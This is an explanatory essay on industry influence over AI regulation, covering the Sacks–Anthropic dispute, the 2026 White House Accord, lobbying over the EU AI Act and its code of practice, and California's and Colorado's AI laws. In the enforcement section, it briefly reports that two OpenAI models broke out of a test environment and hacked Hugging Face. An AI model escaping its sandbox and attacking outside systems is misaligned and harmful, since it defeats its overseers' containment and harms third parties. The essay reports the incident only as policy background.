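David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, had published an essay about being afraid of where AI was heading. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

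Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a week later. Amodei said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them, and that it would have preferred a single federal standard to state laws. Amodei also pointed out that SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had supported, spared companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. (They escape its heaviest duties, though a small company that trains a frontier model still has some.)

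The exemption is the strongest part of the reply. The start-up in the example above has $20 million in revenue and would avoid most or all of the cost. A company just over the threshold would pay $5 million out of $500 million in revenue, or 1%. Anthropic would pay too, since its revenue was then about $7 billion a year. A fixed cost would even put it at a slight disadvantage to Google, whose parent company had about fifty times as much revenue. The charge that Anthropic shut out start-ups is therefore wrong about this law.

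Anthropic could gain from a law that requires every large developer to publish a safety policy and test results for its models. Anthropic already published both before California required large developers to do so, so the law would add little work for Anthropic, but its competitors may have to hire people and delay releases. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The law would also stop competitors from gaining an advantage by skipping safety work, which would benefit Anthropic and quite possibly the public.

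To meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, Sacks would need to show that a provision departs from the public interest and that Anthropic helped to get it included, not just that Anthropic might gain. His post identified no such provision. The claim that Anthropic was behind the wave of state regulation is also doubtful. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, many of them on subjects with their own supporters, such as deepfakes and chatbots.

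### Safety work as a substitute for law

Sacks thinks that talk of safety produces too much regulation, while Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in "Anti-Regulatory AI" (2025) that companies use safety technology to avoid regulation. They say a company can use privacy techniques such as encryption or synthetic data to argue that existing data laws do not cover what it does. They say it can also use safety evaluations, alignment techniques and open releases of models to steer regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls.

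This could happen with evaluations. Suppose a developer designs a test for whether its model can help someone make a weapon, runs the test and publishes the result. That may be the only test available to a legislator who wants a standard. If the legislator lets companies certify themselves with it, the companies decide both what counts as safe and whether they have passed.

But a government can also take a company's test, make it compulsory and have somebody else run it. A developer that invents a good test makes regulation easier, whatever its motives. Yew and Judge therefore identify a risk, and whether it has come about depends on what governments do with the industry's standards.

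Thomas Metcalf's "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture" (2025) warns supporters of safety regulation that companies could use it to enrich themselves at everyone else's expense, and argues that there are already grounds to worry about this in AI. A rule motivated by sincere concern can still end up serving the industry, so supporters of regulation have their own reason to watch who drafts it.

Voluntary promises, like lobbying, can benefit a company by making a costly law less likely. The public may also benefit if the promised measures work, but it loses if they take the place of a law that would have protected it better.

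### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 Accord

In July 2023, two months after Altman's testimony, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft, report their limitations publicly and develop ways to label AI-generated content. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), 15 companies had joined by the end of 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

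The companies kept these promises unevenly. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting models from theft. Some of them may have had good security that they did not describe, but outsiders could not check.

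The voluntary commitments of 2023 did not at first replace regulation. President Biden built on them in an executive order that October, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the federal reporting requirement and left the voluntary commitments in place.

The Trump administration later returned to voluntary arrangements. In August 2026 it met with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to review a framework for government testing. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that companies could submit advanced models up to 30 days before release.

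On 29 September 2026 Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (some reports list its AI business, xAI, instead). They agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on what their models can do, staff with the power to enforce those controls, outside audits, and review by an independent committee of the board. The agreement followed several AI security incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's technology.

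*'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) draws on reports by Semafor and Politico to describe how the Accord came about. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, got the idea while talking to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner. He discussed it with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch at which the companies agreed to the Accord. Huang gathered support for it, and two of Politico's sources said that he and administration officials also helped shape the text. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but neither company signed.

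### Who sets the standard, and who enforces it

The one-page Accord contained no deadlines, but the administration's AI task force agreed some deadlines with the six companies on 3 December. By the end of December, each company is supposed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

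An audit against a company's internal standards is only as strict as those standards. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The timetable also lets a company hire its auditor a month before its standards must be in place. Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

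Each company will also choose its auditor, and presumably pay for the audit. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues examined a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. AI audits differ from pollution audits, but the auditors have much the same incentive to please a client who can hire someone else.

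Under Ball's proposal for private regulation, the government would authorise and oversee the private bodies that certify developers, a safeguard the Accord lacks. Developers would choose whether to join and which body certified them. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports no stated penalty for a company that breaks the Accord. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Other laws might apply, since the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements. But it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to meet its own minimum standard, and the company might be able to lower the standard instead.

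American chemical companies set up a voluntary programme called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which a gas leak killed thousands of people in India. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members had improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. At the time, the programme had no explicit penalties, and companies could apparently benefit from its reputation without doing much.

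Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump defended self-policing by saying AI models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. Depending on industry expertise in this way can lead to information capture. His argument is also in tension with the August framework, under which the government itself would test models before release.

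There is a reasonable case for the Accord. Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked, so the alternative may have been no federal commitments. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the Accord as a step toward self-regulation but says it leaves questions open. Companies can also adopt a one-page agreement much faster than Congress can pass a law, and change it more easily if it proves to be a mistake.

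Whether the Accord amounts to capture depends mainly on what would have happened without it. On one contestable account of the public interest, someone the developers do not control should check the most capable models. The Accord falls short of that, and the reports of Zuckerberg's role are unusually direct evidence that the industry shaped the text. But those reports do not show that the government would otherwise have adopted something stricter. Trump's opposition to legislation alone could explain the result. The case for corrosive capture would be much stronger if records showed officials had planned binding rules and dropped them after seeing Zuckerberg's draft.

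The Accord is not currently an entry barrier, because it places no obligations on companies that have not signed it. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. If it does, the signatories' internal standards would be an obvious starting point for the new rules, and smaller developers might then have to meet standards that six of the industry's largest companies wrote for themselves.

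## Lobbying over the European Union's AI Act

The White House Accord left AI developers to set their own standards, but the European Union passed a binding law, the AI Act. Companies lobbied over it without the campaign money that AI donors now spend in the United States. They proposed detailed amendments to officials and met with them far more often than civil society groups did. The Act still regulates the companies, but several changes they wanted ended up in the Act, in the code that explains how to comply with it, or in the 2026 amendments that delayed part of it. It is hard to show that lobbying caused these changes, because European governments had their own reasons to want some of them.

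The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then each adopt a position, and the three institutions negotiate the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI by its use, with a few bans, strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and few rules for anything else. This left open how to regulate general-purpose models, which negotiators often called foundation models, because customers can use them for almost anything.

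### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

OpenAI worried that the Act would class all its models as high-risk. Three of its employees raised this with the Commission in June 2022, and in September the company sent EU officials a seven-page paper. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes both, using documents Time obtained through freedom of information requests.

OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, even if customers might use it in high-risk ways. It opposed an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work, and said labelling rules would be enough. It wanted exemptions for some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or writing exam questions for a person to check. It also wanted to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new official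 assessment.

Parliament's text of June 2023 matched the first three requests. It did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, it left out the amendment, and it exempted systems that only assist human decisions. This text was Parliament's position for the trilogues, though Perrigo calls it the final text. The Act that became law in 2024 still matches those requests fairly closely. General-purpose models fall outside the high-risk category, labelling rules cover AI-generated content, and a company can decide for itself that a system in a high-risk field poses no significant risk.

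OpenAI's paper was probably not the only reason for this outcome. In March 2023, six months after OpenAI sent it to Commission and Council officials, Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), members of Parliament reported 67 meetings about AI that month, the most of any month that year, and by June Parliament had settled on separate, lighter duties for such systems. Microsoft, Google and some politicians had also argued for regulating uses rather than models. One of those politicians, the conservative Axel Voss, objected that the proposal would cover many activities that were not risky at all.

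Corporate Europe Observatory and its frequent partner LobbyControl campaign against corporate lobbying and are critical of the industry, but their counts come from meetings that officials and politicians disclosed. In 2023, up to the autumn, companies and trade associations accounted for 185 of the 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament reported. They also had 84 of the 97 that senior Commission officials held, compared with 12 for civil society groups. Meta also sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions and a justification for each change, which few campaign groups could afford to do.

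In May 2023, the same month he asked US senators for a licensing agency, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat. His positions can be partly reconciled, since a licence for the most capable models is a narrower rule than a high-risk label for every general-purpose model. However, in the 2022 paper OpenAI also offered its own safety measures as a reason to spare it legal duties, which is the kind of substitution Yew and Judge warn about.

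### France, Germany and Italy change course

By October 2023 the trilogue negotiators were considering outside audits for the most capable models. At a Council working group on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any regulation of foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Later that month the three governments circulated a joint paper proposing codes of conduct with no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). They argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself.

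Mistral, a French start-up, was central to the lobbying. It launched in May 2023 and raised €105 million within four weeks, when France had no other serious candidate for a "European ChatGPT". Fortune (2023) reports that Cédric O, a co-founder and former French digital minister, led its lobbying. O also helped to organise an open letter in which 150 European companies complained of disproportionate compliance costs. He wrote that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models. O and Arthur Mensch, another Mistral co-founder, sat on a new French committee on AI alongside representatives of Google and Meta. The German government was keen to support Aleph Alpha, a start-up backed by SAP and Bosch.

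O was making an entry-barrier argument, that strict rules would keep European start-ups from catching up with American companies. But the American companies wanted lighter rules too. Google asked governments to reject the special tier for advanced models. Mistral could make the same case more persuasively, because helping it looked like industrial policy rather than a favour to Silicon Valley. (Its investors included Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google.)

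Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, blamed pressure from Mistral and Aleph Alpha for the three governments' position. That is plausible, but the pressure may have mattered less if the governments already wanted national AI champions. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, said Europe's competitiveness "depends crucially" on developing AI there.

The three governments did not get their exemption. After 36 hours of talks in December 2023, negotiators agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models. According to Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), every provider must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of particularly powerful models must also assess and reduce the "systemic risks" these models may pose. Corporate Europe Observatory considers these duties badly watered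 down. They are still far from what the joint paper proposed, because they are law and the Commission can fine companies that break them. But the negotiators left much of the detail to a code of practice, which gave companies another chance to influence the rules.

### Who could reach the drafters of the code

The code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that do not sign must prove compliance by other means. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to draft the code, and nearly 1,000 participants gave them comments.

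Developers had better access than other participants. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that developers attended special workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and participants said they never received the minutes. In the general meetings, participants had to submit questions beforehand through an app and could respond to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

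The investigation also found that consultants helping the Commission run the process had ties to the developers. One of them, Wavestone, received a Microsoft partner award while it was working on the code. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. An outside expert on conflicts of interest told the investigators such ties were not automatically a conflict, though they could be a problem. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman.

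Consulting developers separately made sense because the code applies only to them and they know the most about how to test their models. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers, which was true of the general meetings. But developers had a bargaining advantage that nobody else had, because the code would be of little use if the largest companies refused to sign. Meta said early in 2025 that it would refuse without significant changes.

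The table below shows several ways the drafts then changed. The first three rows come from Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation, and the last two from Torchio and Goodger's *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025).

| Subject | Earlier draft | Later draft | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Risk that developers must assess | Optional risk | Second to third draft |
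| Training data obtained from others | "Due diligence" on copyright | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information | Second to third draft |
| Uses of a model that infringe copyright | Prohibited | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output | Second to third draft |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No protection in the code | Third draft to final code |
| Separate lists of compulsory and optional risks | Included | Removed | Third draft to final code |

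The change on discrimination is the best documented. Google and Microsoft had asked governments, in identical words, to move discrimination to the optional list, and the next draft moved it there. This is close to the evidence that Carpenter and Moss ask for, but the drafters may also have had a legal reason. The Act ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of powerful models, and Tech Policy Press suggests that the drafters did not think risks to human rights came mainly from those capabilities. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes fundamental rights.

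The industry then lost some of its gains. The final code of July 2025 requires developers to consider whether other risks, including those to fundamental rights, are systemic, although Torchio and Goodger still want it to name discrimination. It also keeps external evaluations of the riskiest models, which companies had resisted. Torchio and Goodger criticise the late concessions and the Commission's growing secrecy, but call the result "an acceptable compromise". Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta did not. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said it went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*.

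### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The AI part took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start. These duties include managing risks and meeting standards of accuracy and transparency.

The amendments delayed the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that assess CVs, exams or loan applications, by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for high-risk systems built into regulated products moved by a year, to 2 August 2028. The amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Those bans start on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

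Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposal with the industry's requests. Two trade associations, CCIA and DigitalEurope, had asked for a delay until at least 12 months after the relevant technical standards or guidance appeared. DigitalEurope also wanted to abolish the public register of AI systems. The Commission proposed that companies should no longer have to register systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk. It had held five "reality check" workshops while preparing the package. Of the 138 attendees, 114 were companies and nine were civil society groups, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026).

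The two groups also estimate that the tech sector's spending on lobbying EU institutions rose from €113 million a year in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that tech companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025. Meta spends the most, at more than €10 million a year, compared with about $26 million on federal lobbying in the United States. The EU figures cover lobbying on every digital law, not only the AI Act, and companies declare them to a register that LobbyControl itself considers unreliable.

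Late technical standards explain the delay at least as well as lobbying does. The Act sets general duties, and two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to turn them into specifications, but the standards were not ready. A bank that had to prove in August 2026 that its loan software was accurate enough would have had no agreed way to do it. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the missing standards as part of the reasoning for the delay. Large companies help write the standards, so they may have had some part in the lateness, but neither campaign group shows that they caused it.

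Many member states were not ready either. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact for enforcing the Act, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. National governments also had to approve the delay, and several had wanted lighter rules since 2023.

People well outside the tech industry also worried about competitiveness. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, gave the Commission a report on Europe's economy in which he named the AI Act as a target for deregulation. Less than two weeks later, Meta amplified the message by coordinating an open letter on behalf of European business. LobbyControl found that at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or were close partners. The US government also pressed the Commission,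 and Kaplan had said that Meta would ask President Trump for help if EU rules discriminated against it.

The delay mainly helps companies that sell or use AI for particular tasks, many of them European, rather than the largest AI developers. Meta had asked for a pause in the whole Act, but the duties on general-purpose models stayed in force and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule. Meta has since complained that the Omnibus "falls significantly short".

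### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order changes. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Asked in September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

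The Commission may struggle to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Britain's AI Security Institute had about 250 a year earlier. After two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

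The code requires developers to report serious incidents, but they need not send regulators a full safety report until they release a model. Torchio and Goodger had warned in 2025 that regulators might therefore discover dangerous abilities too late. In 2023 Microsoft had asked governments to exempt foundation models that were not yet on the market. The code's weak coverage of unreleased models resembles that request, but this does not show that Microsoft caused it. Until regulators get earlier reports or more staff, they will depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them, which leaves them open to information capture.

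## State AI laws in California, Colorado and New York

Congress has not passed a general AI law like the EU's, so American states have been writing their own. California, Colorado and New York each began with a strict bill or law and ended with a weaker one. Technology companies lobbied against the strict versions and got much of what they wanted. But the governors also had doubts, and Colorado's governor had them two years before the lawsuit that shortly preceded the repeal. The companies also disagreed about California's strict bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Elon Musk endorsed it, and Anthropic gave it qualified support after getting it amended.

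### SB 1047 and its opponents

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million of damage.

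Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan. The developer would then have had to test the model, and could not have released it if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, under audit rules approved by a new state board. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

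SB 1047 was still weaker than the licence Altman had asked Congress for a year earlier, because developers would not have needed the state's permission to release a model. OpenAI opposed it anyway. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because the risks concern national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It also warned that engineers and companies might leave California. The letter is consistent with Altman's testimony, which also called for a federal rule. But the federal bills OpenAI said it supported dealt with research, education and a government institute for AI safety. None would have put duties like SB 1047's on OpenAI, and Congress still has not passed a law that does.

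Meta and Google also wrote to lawmakers that the bill would hurt AI development in California, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). In a letter circulated by Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, more than 130 founders claimed that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their products. In fact, the bill at that stage made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing, and the final version had only civil penalties.

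Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Governor Gavin Newsom, as a lobbyist, according to Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Other opponents included the investor Ron Conway, who had supported both Newsom and Wiener.

Some people feared that SB 1047 would itself lead to entry-barrier capture. When Newsom vetoed it, Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech" (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). But the bill would have covered a start-up only if it spent more than $100 million on training a model, or more than $10 million on adapting a covered one. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which would supposedly have gained from the barrier, all lobbied against the bill.

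Open-source developers had a better objection. SB 1047 would have required a developer to consider what other people might do by modifying its model. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot take it back or monitor how people change it, so Meta argued that developers would stop publishing their models. The bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled. Meta had a commercial interest in this argument, since its Llama models had been downloaded more than 300 million times, but others made it too. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the software company Databricks, predicted that foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American models within a year if the bill passed. Chinese companies now make the best open models, even though the bill did not become law.

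Among leading AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun of Meta opposed it. Li's own start-up had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

### What Anthropic and Musk wanted

Anthropic first said it would support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. *AI Safety Newsletter #40* from the Center for AI Safety, which backed the bill, lists several of Anthropic's requests, including dropping a planned state agency called the Frontier Model Division and limiting penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Wiener made these two changes in August 2024.

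Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and what the company had suggested. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. Anthropic accepted stricter rules than OpenAI, Google or Meta did, but it also helped to weaken the bill. It argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked best, so the state should hold companies responsible for the harm they cause instead of prescribing in detail how to prevent it. This argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company that already has a safety plan.

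Musk, whose company xAI would probably have had to comply with the bill, called it "a tough call" but said California should probably pass it. Fortune reported that he cited the risk to the public.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objections, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), were that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, that it ignored whether people used a model for risky or basic tasks, and that it wasn't based on strong enough evidence about what AI systems can do. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

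A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also takes no account of how people use a model, so his first two objections apply to it too. The main difference is that SB 53 demands much less of developers, which suggests the burden on them mattered more to Newsom than his veto message implied. His third objection holds up better, because he convened a group of experts after the veto and SB 53 follows several of its recommendations. If nobody is sure which safeguards work, it makes some sense to start by requiring companies to disclose what they do.

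Industry pressure probably contributed to the veto. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that observers considered lobbying by technology and venture capital firms a key factor, along with opposition from prominent California members of Congress. According to Roll Call (2024), those members wrote that methods for reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill largely ignored existing harms such as deepfakes. Google was a major donor to three of the bill's opponents in Congress, though they may have favoured the industry even without its donations.

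Supporters of the bill, including Hollywood celebrities, also lobbied Newsom. In *California Blinks*, by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, political scientist Thad Kousser suggested another explanation, that officials without technical expertise may have heard so many people in the industry call the bill dangerous that a veto seemed the safer choice. This would be a form of information capture.

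Some observers wondered whether Newsom, who had presidential ambitions, wanted to avoid making enemies in a rich industry. That would still be a form of industry influence, because a politician who expects to need an industry's support is responding to its power even without being lobbied.

### What survived in SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The table compares its text, from GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), with the bill that Newsom vetoed.

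| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but the plan must describe the use of outside assessors |
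| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban, but large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessment |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Required | Dropped |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors working on risk | Employees responsible for managing serious risks |
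| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| New oversight board | Yes | No |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans, as leading developers already did voluntarily, and they can be fined for breaking them. But developers write the plans themselves, and the law doesn't require an outside auditor to check whether they follow them.

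SB 53's fines are also much smaller than those in SB 1047. For a model with $500 million in computing costs, the first fine under SB 1047 could have reached $50 million, fifty times the maximum under SB 53. However, those fines would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent danger, while SB 53's also apply to missing or false reports.

SB 53 also narrowed the requirement to report model theft. Under SB 1047, developers would have had to report a theft if it clearly made a critical harm more likely. Under SB 53, they have to tell California about a theft only if it results in death or injury. On Culpepper's theory, companies should do best on details like this, which are easy to miss.

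Wiener's new bill also became weaker during 2025. In July it still required outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law does not. The report by Newsom's experts does not obviously explain this change, since it called for openness about outside evaluations as well as the companies' own, as quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

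The same analysis lists eight organisations that opposed SB 53 shortly before it passed. They included the California Chamber of Commerce and trade associations such as TechNet and the CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta. No frontier developer appeared on the list under its own name, but companies can stay silent on a popular bill while their trade association opposes it.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and had reasons to prefer it to SB 1047. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic objected to the identity checks for cloud customers, the short deadline for reporting incidents and the broad protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 dropped the checks, lengthened the deadline for most incidents and gave fewer people whistleblower protection. But Anthropic did not get everything it asked for. In the same letter, it called for the law to make companies liable for catastrophes and warned that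 transparency alone would let them declare "very weak safety and security practices". SB 53 left out SB 1047's liability provisions.

If the public interest requires independent checks on the riskiest models, the loss of the audit and the release ban meets the second part of Carpenter and Moss's test. The industry's lobbying against SB 1047 is well documented and plausibly made a veto more likely. The evidence about SB 53 is thinner, because the match between Anthropic's complaints and the final text does not show who asked for each change in 2025. Wiener also knew that Newsom had vetoed the stricter version, so he had reason to write a milder one whether or not any company asked.

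### Colorado replaces its law before it takes effect

The Colorado AI Act of May 2024 covered "high-risk" systems that play a substantial part in deciding who gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance, health care or education, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It required developers of these systems and businesses that use them to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which a system unlawfully disadvantages people because of characteristics such as age or race.

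Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. The state first moved its starting date from February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it. The Justice Department also challenged it in court, after an executive order directed the department to challenge state AI laws. A federal court temporarily blocked the Act's enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). No court had decided whether the Act was valid when Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

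The replacement removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops the mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments (Particle News). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects that "many important safety and testing requirements" are gone (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

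The 2024 Act would have required an employer that uses software to rank job applicants to assess the software's effects and take care that it did not discriminate against, for example, older people. The replacement requires the employer to tell applicants about the software and give those it rejects certain rights afterwards. Other laws still forbid age discrimination, but a rejected applicant may have no way of discovering it, because they see only the decision in their own case. Showing that the software ranks older people lower takes data on many applicants.

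PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is more favourable, describing the new law as a shift of attention from the technology to its results. A few provisions support this view. The law voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's discriminatory use of a system the law covers, according to Holland & Knight (2026). It also has no exemption for small businesses that use AI. But the law mainly requires companies to tell people that a system was used to assess them, whereas the 2024 Act required companies to check for unfairness in advance.

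Polis signed the replacement less than three weeks after the court's order, which suggests that the lawsuits contributed to the repeal. But he had already expressed concerns when he signed the original in 2024, and had asked for revisions before it took effect. Legislators then tried to amend it for two years, over three sessions, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr. Robert Rodriguez, the state senate's majority leader, sponsored both the 2024 Act and its replacement, which passed with broad support from both parties. The 30 June deadline also gave legislators a reason to settle the matter that spring.

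Companies had been pressing for changes long before xAI sued, and legislators probably listened to others besides AI developers. Colorado's replacement law makes special accommodations for insurers, lenders and health care companies, all of which use these systems. Federal threats alone don't explain the change well either, since Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after President Trump warned them not to. However, Colorado faced a Justice Department lawsuit, which is a more serious threat than a general warning.

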